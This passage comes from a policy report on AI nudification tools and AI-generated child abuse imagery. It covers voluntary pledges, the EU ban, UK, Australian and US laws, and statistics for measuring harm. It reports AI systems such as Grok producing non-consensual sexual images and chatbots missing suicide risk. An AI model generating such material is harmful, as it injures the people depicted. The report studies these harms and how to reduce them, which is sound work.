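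The argument that one more unsafe model makes no difference also tends to be self-fulfilling, because each developer who acts on it gives people who misuse models a better tool and gives the next developer the same excuse. The effects of a release last a long time because users build add-ons, guides and communities around the models they adopt. For example, models trained on LAION's original dataset remained in common use after the cleaned version came out.

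## Commitments, laws and regulators

A developer that makes its model safer can lose users to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every developer reduces that disadvantage. Some rules require companies to prevent abuse before they release a product, others require websites to remove an image after a victim finds and reports it, and many do some of both.

| Rule | Before release or use | After harm |
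|---|---|---|
| Thorn's principles (voluntary) | Clean the data, test the model, mark its outputs | Remove abusive models and tools |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Don't offer a system without adequate safeguards | Correct misuse that the company observes or hears about |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks | Platforms act on reports of illegal content |
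| UK law | Don't make tools for creating CSAM | Remove intimate images within 48 hours |
| Australian codes and standards | AI services reduce the risk of CSAM and of harm to children | Remove intimate images within 24 hours of an official notice |
| US Take It Down Act | Nothing | Remove intimate images within 48 hours |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Plan how the chatbot responds to suicidal users | Penalties or lawsuits |

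### The pledges of April 2024

In April 2024, ten companies publicly committed to the principles in Thorn's paper: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. The list that Thorn (2024) published does not include xAI, Alibaba or Hugging Face, although Hugging Face contributed to the paper.

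The promises follow Thorn's three stages, from cleaning training data to removing nudification services from platforms and search results. The companies also agreed to invest in research, publish their progress, and encourage other developers to take responsibility for safety.

None of these promises comes with a numerical target or a penalty, and some are loosely worded. For example, companies need only consider watermarks "as technically feasible". The promises cover only children, so a company could keep all of them and still offer a tool that makes fake nude images of adult women, provided it reliably refused pictures of children.

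In October 2025, Thorn reported that in the first year companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery, and filtered several training datasets. They had also sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material, though some of that material was unrelated to AI.

The list of what companies had missed is more informative:

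- Some used general filters for adult content to clean their data, which can miss abuse images.
- Too few had a plan for concept fusion, especially outside images and video.
- Developers of open-weight models had not consistently carried over the safeguards they used for closed ones, and almost no open release had adopted ways of tracing outputs.
- Model-hosting sites and search engines did not consistently check uploads or remove nudification tools from results.
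- Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using coding tools and AI agents to build nudification tools or automate sexual extortion.

The figures are too weak to support Thorn's claim that the achievements demonstrate that safety by design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. Companies supplied much of the data, and Thorn did not verify it. A company that blocked 300,000 attempts might have let through 3,000 or three million, and we can't tell which without the total number of attempts and a check of what got through. A rise in blocked attempts could mean a better filter or more people trying. Counts of reports can also mislead, as Amazon's withdrawn reports showed.

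Journalists and regulators can still hold companies to these public pledges. Thorn is trying to turn them into a technical standard through the IEEE, an engineering body whose standards include Wi-Fi. In September 2025 the working group voted to send its draft to a ballot. The standard would also be voluntary, but a regulator or a large customer could require companies to follow it.

### What the EU ban prohibits

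The European Union added its ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had not included the ban in the amendments it proposed in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the Council, which represents national governments, introduced one in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own version at about the same time. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers two kinds of AI system from 2 December 2026:

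- systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent";
- systems that generate or alter CSAM, unless national law provides a defence.

Taken alone, these definitions could cover almost any capable image generator. The regulation therefore limits when a company breaks the law by offering a system. One case is a system intended to produce the forbidden material, such as a website that advertises undressing. The other is a general-purpose system that meets both of these conditions:

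1. Its design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse.

A general-purpose generator can therefore stay on the market even if it can produce nudity, provided its safeguards are good enough. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law, list safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks, output filters and abuse detection. The recitals describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They also state that companies should plan for people who try to get around the safeguards.

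The rules for users are narrower. A user breaks the EU ban only by using a tool for the purpose of creating such images, as the student in the earlier example did when he undressed a classmate's photograph. Someone who gets a nude picture by accident does not break it. Using a poorly protected generator for something lawful is also allowed, even if the company broke the law by offering it.

A website that sells sexual edits of real people can operate lawfully only if the people pictured consent. Under the recitals, it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A box where the uploader claims to have permission hardly qualifies, because it records nothing from the person in the photograph.

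### Pictures the ban leaves out

For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of specified intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, invented people and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Editing an image to put a woman in a bikini therefore usually falls outside the ban, even if she never agreed to it.

This gap is large because most of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on Grok did not involve exposing more of the body. The ban could cover some of them if the result showed sexual activity or see-through clothing. But a company could comply with the ban and still let people produce much of the abuse that women reported in January 2026.

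The regulation is more careful about edits to existing intimate pictures. Changing the background or brightness of a nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, but exposing more of the person's intimate parts or changing the sexual activity does. Because it compares the edited picture with the original, this test is close to a rule against making a real person look more sexual, but it covers only intimate parts and explicit acts.

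The exception for CSAM depends on national law. The recitals mention police work and red teaming to check whether a system complies. Like the UK's authorised testing, the exception could let companies test for the illegal material directly, but only in countries whose law provides the defence. A company working across the EU may therefore commit a crime in one member state by running a test that is lawful in another.

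### Open-weight models under the ban

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its list of prohibited practices, which now includes nudification. What counts as reasonable under the ban still depends on how the developer releases the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. Nobody can expect a developer to correct copies it no longer controls as it would correct a hosted service.

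The most important words for open models are "without requiring significant technical modification". Switching off a separate safety filter is so easy that it probably isn't a significant modification. Fine-tuning is much harder to classify. It can take only minutes, and downloading someone else's add-on file takes even less effort. If such fine-tuning counts as significant, developers of open models will have little legal reason to make their models resist it. If it doesn't, many current open models may be unlawful to offer in Europe, because no published defence reliably withstands fine-tuning.

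The rules also shift responsibility to people who modify models. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that if someone deliberately removes safeguards from an open model, the modified version counts as a new system and that person is liable for it. This is fair to the original developer, but it is of little use to a victim when the person liable is an anonymous user who has uploaded an add-on and disappeared.

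### Who enforces the ban

National authorities supervise most systems. Germany's is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, according to Köver. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore supervise Grok on X, while a national authority would usually supervise a small nudification site running on someone else's model.

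The AI Office can demand information and access to a system, inspect premises in the EU and order changes. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

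A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier.

Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives almost the same figures from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, and says the only site that seemed to be down was governed by Estonian law. The two reports are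 probably not independent, because a co-author of the first has also worked with Agora.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test was ethical, but it couldn't prove the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the person in the picture doesn't exist. A site could claim it would have blocked a real woman's photograph. Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or creating a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

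At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The labels may be wrong, but evidence of which models nudification tools use is rare.

A first-day check is too early to judge the ban, but it shows that few operators left the market voluntarily. The Commission began with the companies that help people find the tools. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. These companies have offices, revenue and lawyers in Europe, so a regulator can put pressure on them much more easily than on an anonymous website.

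### What Europe relied on before

The information requests relied on the Digital Services Act, an older law governing online platforms. *Targeted and Ignored*, an October brief for Agora (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), argued that Europe's existing rules applied only after the harm, relied on victims to find and report images, and placed the strongest duties on the largest platforms. Most of the images were on small sites, often outside the EU. The brief also counted women in the European Parliament who appeared in or were associated with such material.

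The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk of gender-based violence in advance, but smaller sites only have to respond to notices. European data protection law prohibits sexual deepfakes of identifiable people more clearly, but enforcement usually depends on a complaint, and many operators are anonymous or abroad. Even a successful complaint may remove only one web address from search results. Shultz and colleagues found 47 search records still listed on Google more than a month after authorities seized the site they led to.

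The new ban addresses the first criticism, because a regulator can now act against a tool before anyone reports a picture. It addresses the others less well. Shultz and colleagues wanted it to cover "gateway" sites, which place a woman's portrait and biography beside a link to a nudification tool. These sites may help people commit abuse without offering an AI system themselves. The EU still has no fixed deadline for removing an image, whereas the brief says the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

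### The United Kingdom

British law has separate rules for the person who makes an image, the maker of the tool and the platform that carries it. Since February 2026, anyone in England and Wales who intentionally creates a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to create one, commits an offence. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody shared the image.

The offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 for tools that create child abuse images depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. It suits a model fine-tuned on abuse material, but not a poorly protected general-purpose generator. In January 2026 the government said it would use the same legislation to ban companies from supplying tools designed to undress people in images. That approach is also narrower than the EU's, which can cover a general product with inadequate safeguards.

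Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It proposed that certain services use hash matching to find known intimate images shared without consent, and in February 2026 it announced it would speed up its decision. Because hash matching can't recognise a newly generated picture, the measure would mainly limit further harm from images already identified.

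The Online Safety Act also covers chatbots unevenly. Parliament designed it mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so a chatbot that talks privately with one person, as Grok does on its separate app and website, could escape many of its duties. In February 2026, the government promised to apply the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### Australia

Australia has regulated AI products directly since December 2024, when an industry standard under its Online Safety Act began requiring providers of high-risk image and text generators to reduce the risk that people use them to make CSAM. The standard also covers platforms that distribute models, where one person can upload an altered model and thousands can download it.

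Further codes to protect children from legal but harmful material took effect in March 2026. They require providers of companion chatbots that could produce sexual content, or encourage self-harm or disordered eating, to check users' ages or keep such material away from children. Companies that breach a code or standard face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner can order intimate images of adults to be removed within 24 hours, half the time American and British laws allow.

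In late 2025, a British company behind several widely used nudification services blocked Australian visitors after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, formally warned it. The block made the services harder to reach from Australia, but it did not stop people in other countries from uploading photographs of Australian women.

### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

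The Act gives many victims a new right, but it barely touches the tools that make the images. A nudification site that sends the picture only to its customer has published nothing and hosts no forum, and a company can comply fully with the Act without changing its model. The Act also depends on each victim finding the picture. During the surge on Grok, a woman could have reported one image and had another appear before the deadline for removing the first had passed.

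State laws do more to prevent harm from chatbots. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit pictures. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

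These laws are a sensible minimum but are likely to miss some of the worst failures. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk, so a company could have an excellent crisis procedure that its chatbot never starts. California's extra protections apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies less reason to find out. The proposed SAFE KIDS Act would go further by requiring risk assessments in advance.

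### Proceedings against X and xAI

The Grok case shows how slowly these laws work once abuse has begun. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of Grok on X under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether the Act works. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce those it has, and argues that the Act's duty to manage risks should have helped prevent the scandal. She adds that if regulators can't act effectively on child abuse images, they will struggle even more with content whose harm people dispute.

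Her argument is convincing for X, which the Act's strongest duties clearly cover. It doesn't apply to the small websites those duties leave out. Europe needed the new ban to cover those sites, but the ban will have the same problem if nobody enforces it.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but this was for other breaches and came before the surge of Grok images. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. Neither the fine nor the remedies settle the Grok investigation.

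Ofcom opened its own investigation of X in January 2026. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada finished one in June and secured annual independent audits. In the United States, courts have yet to test the allegations in lawsuits by two state attorneys general and in proposed class actions. Of all these proceedings, the Canadian one has produced the most useful result for safety by design, because auditors can check the product repeatedly, while a penalty only punishes past conduct.

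### Free expression, vagueness and small developers

Laws against sexual images can also restrict satire, art and journalism. According to its recitals, the EU ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and only where the system increases nudity or explicitness without consent. An artist can still paint a politician nude in an obviously unrealistic style or generate a nude image of an invented person. The ban forbids a realistic fake nude of the politician made without consent, even as satire, but this restriction is small compared with the harm such images cause.

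The objection is stronger against rapid removal. A platform with 48 hours to decide may delete a lawful picture because checking it costs more than losing it, and someone could file a false complaint to silence a critic. The Take It Down Act requires complainants to state in good faith that the image is non-consensual, but gives the person who posted it no formal way to appeal. Letting posters appeal while the picture stays offline would protect speech better without exposing the victim for longer.

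Companies can also fairly complain that the EU ban is vague. Its text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while its recitals allow safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. Neither sets a maximum success rate for attempts to produce it. A generator with a Q of 10 clearly produces such images reproducibly, but companies can't tell from this wording whether a Q of 10,000 would be enough. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know the final interpretation.

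The usual objections to a fixed list of measures, that it would soon be out of date and that companies would do nothing beyond it, justify leaving the choice of safeguards open, but not the level of protection. Guidelines could require companies to report the number of attempts, the kinds of misuser they tested for and the results after fine-tuning. They could also raise the expected standard as methods improve.

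Small developers have the most to lose from uncertainty. According to Köver, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warns that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The regulation addresses this concern by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and by making people who remove safeguards responsible for the result. The AI Act also limits fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €140,000 instead of €35 million.

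The same limit protects a small company that runs a nudification site for profit. If it earned €2 million a year, the maximum fine would be less than a month's revenue, and the company might treat it as a business expense. Authorities therefore also need to use their power to take such a system off the market, and to get payment companies and web hosts to stop serving the site.

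## Measuring whether harm falls

Laws and safeguards exist to reduce abuse, but companies and regulators mostly publish figures about their own activity, such as blocked prompts, deleted models and fines. To judge safety by design by its results, someone has to answer three separate questions:

- Does a safeguard work in a test? Creţu and colleagues answered this for child filtering by measuring Q.
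- Does it reduce misuse of that product? The restrictions on Grok very probably did so on X.
- Does the total amount of abuse fall, or do people move to another tool?

A model that passes a safety test won't necessarily be misused less, because the people who would have misused it may already prefer another one. Reducing misuse of one product may not reduce total abuse either, since a person whom Grok refuses can go to a nudification site. Measuring total abuse requires a count across all tools. Several organisations publish figures that look like such a count, but each measures something narrower.

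### Reports to NCMEC

The most widely quoted figures come from NCMEC, whose CyberTipline receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning training data, and none of them contained information that investigators could act on. NCMEC divides most of the others into six groups:

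| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
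| A connection with AI, but too little information to say what it was | Over 133,000 |

Reports about training data therefore make up about three-quarters of the 1.5 million. The six groups add up to about 330,000, which leaves roughly 70,000 reports unexplained.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM, which matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. About 80% of these reports involve no text prompt. They suggest that somebody had an abuse file, but not necessarily that AI produced a new one. Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly concern finished AI-generated material.

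Published figures for the first half of 2025 conflict. Some papers give more than 440,000 reports, while Pfefferkorn cites a New York Times figure of 485,000, of which 380,000 came from Amazon. Newspapers and politicians took the larger figure as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, although none of Amazon's reports involved such images. The full-year breakdown is a better source because it separates Amazon's reports from the rest.

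Pfefferkorn traces the confusion partly to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, text prompts, known abuse images that users uploaded, and images in training data.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says the research institute Childlight compared this total with the 4,700 reports from 2023, a rise of about 8,400%. A comparison with 2024 should leave out Amazon in both years. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of these are in that year's total, reports from all other sources rose about elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

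It isn't clear how much of this increase reflects more abuse. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material* cites Wired's finding that OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. More users, better detection or more abuse could each produce such a jump. NCMEC attributes a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 partly to a 2024 law that requires companies to report it. A developer that improves its detection may increase the number of reports while making its product safer.

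NCMEC's staff also label individual files. They classified more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. These labels come closer than the tick box to measuring AI-generated material, but copies can inflate the count. Across all company reports in 2025, 48% of images and 28% of videos were unique.

NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM. This is a count of children rather than files, but it is a minimum because it excludes victims nobody has identified.

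### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts only images and videos that its analysts have assessed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated items for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together. The 2024 figure below is the difference between these two numbers.

| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos |
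|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The increase in videos produced the most dramatic statistic in this field. In January 2026, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) announced a rise of 26,362%, based on 3,440 videos in 2025:

(3,440 − 13) / 13 × 100 ≈ 26,362%

The size of this percentage depends mostly on the 13 videos found in 2024. One more video that year would have lowered the rise by almost 1,900 percentage points, to 24,471%. A single report can easily contain 13 files, since the average report of AI-generated material in 2025 contained about 16. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) uses a final count of 3,443 videos, three more than the earlier count, which raises the percentage to 26,385%.

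The increase is almost certainly real. Several open video models came out in 2025, and a few chance finds could not explain a jump from 13 to more than 3,400. But the two counts are clearer than the percentage.

Over the same period, the number of AI-generated images fell by about a third. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reported that images and videos together rose by 14%. The trend in 2025 was therefore a decline, modest growth or very rapid growth, depending on which files are counted. IWF's analysts think some people may have switched from making images to making videos, in which case the fall in images could be mistaken for a success.

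The number of images rose again in 2026. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 6,310 in six months, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure used for this comparison as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. More importantly, the comparison sets half a year against a full one. If the pace continued, 2026 would end with about 12,600 images, nearly three times as many as in 2025 but less than twice as many as in 2024.

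IWF's counts depend on three things:

images counted = images in circulation × share that analysts find × share they recognise as AI-generated

IWF acknowledges that the share analysts find changes with where they search and what the public reports. According to Euronews, analysts label an item as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is, or if its creator left information about how they made it. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the share that analysts recognise as AI-generated may be falling. IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that her experts can often identify some images as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

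A drop in this count would be weak evidence that safeguards had worked, because the count could also fall if image generators became more realistic and analysts recognised a smaller share of the images as AI-generated. If the number of images in circulation doubled while that share fell from 80% to 40%, the count would stay the same.

AI-generated material still made up only 1% of the criminal images and about 5% of the criminal videos that IWF found in 2025. So a safeguard could greatly reduce AI-generated material without visibly changing the total amount of CSAM.

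### Children's own reports

Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, children said the image was fake in 420 reports, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Analysts confirmed CSAM in 268 of the 2026 reports, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

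These reports come from the people safeguards are meant to protect, so they are more relevant than a count of files on a forum. But they include pictures edited without AI. They also leave out children who don't know about the picture, don't know about the service or are too ashamed to use it. A school campaign that encouraged victims to come forward would raise the number of reports, even if abuse was falling.

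### What surveys can add

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. Researchers ask a random sample of teenagers or women about their experiences, then estimate how common the abuse is in the whole population. The result depends heavily on the question:

- "Has anyone ever made a fake nude image of you?" is a poor way to track change, because a person who was a victim in 2024 will still answer yes in 2027. A question about the past 12 months can show a fall.
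- "Do you know anyone this has happened to?" produces much higher numbers. If a boy targets one girl in a class of 30 and everybody hears about it, 3% of the class are victims but the other 97% know one.
- A question about "digital violence" or "image abuse" may include real photographs, threats and insults, so the answers can't show what generative AI contributed.

Survey results also depend on who was asked. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, which found that 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. The percentage applies only to women who had already experienced such violence, not to all women in politics, and deepfakes are only one form of it. The figure shows how serious the consequences can be, but it doesn't measure how many women have been victims.

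Small samples also make it hard to detect change. If 3% of 1,000 teenagers say someone made a fake nude image of them in the past year, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. A fall to 2% the next year could easily be due to chance. Surveys also can't count victims who don't know that a picture exists.

### The audit of the European Parliament

Researchers can search directly for abusive images of public figures. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photographs. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

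The phrase "associated with" covers very different situations, and one member can be in several groups:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery that was online at the time | 8 |
| A page with the member's portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool | 22 |
| Another active result for the name, such as a forum request or a page of source photographs | 11 |
| A search result whose content the researchers could no longer find | 37 |
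| A search result for a site that authorities had taken down | 26 |

All eight members with imagery online were women, about 3% of the women in the Parliament. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to this industry, not how many women appear in deepfakes. Some cases may never have involved a picture, because websites also misuse politicians' names to attract visitors from search engines.

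The audit could also miss victims. It covered only pages Google had indexed on the chosen sites, so it couldn't find pictures in private chats or on phones. Its results are also weak evidence of how often ordinary women are targeted, since politicians are much better known.

Repeating the audit every year would give a useful trend, but the researchers would need to report the rows separately. Authorities seized one of the sites in June, but its pages still appeared in searches for ten members nearly four months later, so the headline total could stay at 50 even if every live image disappeared. A fixed list of 200 sites could also show a fall that hadn't happened, if operators close those sites and open new ones. Researchers should therefore repeat the search on both the original list and an updated one.

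### What happens after a ban or closure

When a tool disappears, some of its users stop and others switch to a substitute. This switching is called displacement. Suppose closing a nudification site prevents it from producing 8,000 pictures a month, while other tools produce 6,000 more than they otherwise would have. Three-quarters of the activity has moved, but total abuse has still fallen by 2,000 pictures a month. Closing a tool can therefore reduce abuse despite displacement, but measuring the reduction requires tracking the other tools too.

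Existing before-and-after evidence rarely covers the other tools that users might move to. After X restricted Grok, the share of sexualised images there fell, but nobody has shown where the users went. When Civitai banned models of real people, archivists preserved some of the deleted files, and the best data on other forums begin only after the ban.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) is more pessimistic. Shultz and colleagues also mention early evidence that the tools and sites may move underground when countries pass bans. Both are reasons to doubt that one law or closure will end the abuse. But the material might have spread further without a ban, so its persistence alone doesn't show that the ban had no effect.

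Harm can also fall when nudification apps move underground, because a teenager who could find one in an ordinary app store may not look for one in a private group. The people who do follow the apps there are probably more determined, so a study should measure both the number of users and the number of pictures, since the first could fall a lot while the second falls much less.

### Designing a study of total harm

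To find out whether total harm falls, researchers need to compare places that a measure affects with similar places that it doesn't. Suppose country A enforces a ban on nudification tools and country B does not. Researchers survey women and teenagers in both countries before enforcement begins and again a year later. They ask whether, in the past 12 months, anyone has made or shared a fake intimate image of them. The estimated effect is

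(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the shares of victims in country A before and after, and B₁ and B₂ are the shares in country B. If the share rises from 3.0% to 3.3% in A and from 3.0% to 4.0% in B, the estimate is −0.7 percentage points. The ban would have prevented some abuse even though abuse in country A increased. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look like a failure.

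This assumes the two countries' trends would have matched without the ban. Researchers can check whether they followed the same trend in earlier years, and use several comparison countries in case something unusual happens in one.

The surveys have to be large. Suppose the ban reduces the share in country A from 3% to 2% while country B stays at 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 8,400 people in each of the four surveys, or more than 33,000 responses in total. This is expensive, but a government or the European Commission could easily afford it. Teenagers should be able to answer without a parent or teacher seeing, and everyone surveyed should be told where to find help.

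To measure displacement, the researchers would also track visits to nudification sites, app downloads, the use of modified models, and requests in forums where people make pictures for others. They should cover as many tools as possible and add new ones as they appear. An anonymous survey could ask people whether they had made such an image and what they had used, although many would lie. If visits to the banned tools fell but the share of victims stayed the same as in the comparison countries, people had probably switched to other tools.

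The EU ban offers a chance to do this. Enforcement has barely begun, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia were late in preparing for it. Researchers could compare those countries with others where authorities act sooner, but they would need to run the first survey almost immediately. If a regulator in one country persuades a site to close everywhere, victims in the slower countries will benefit too, and the study will underestimate the effect. A block that applies only to one country's visitors makes it easier to compare the behaviour of people who make the images, although their victims may live elsewhere.

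Companies can answer part of the question faster. When a hosted service introduces a new safeguard in stages, it can compare users who have it with those who don't, and publish both the number of attempts and the number blocked. An outside auditor should check a random sample of the requests that got through.

Harm from chatbots requires different measures, since hardly any of it would appear in NCMEC's or IWF's counts. If a developer has two crisis responses that clinicians consider equally safe, it could randomly assign consenting users to one or the other, then ask weeks later whether they had contacted someone for help. For women facing abuse, researchers could work with domestic violence advocates to find out whether the chatbot's advice led to safer plans or to retaliation. They would have to contact participants in ways that an abusive partner couldn't discover.
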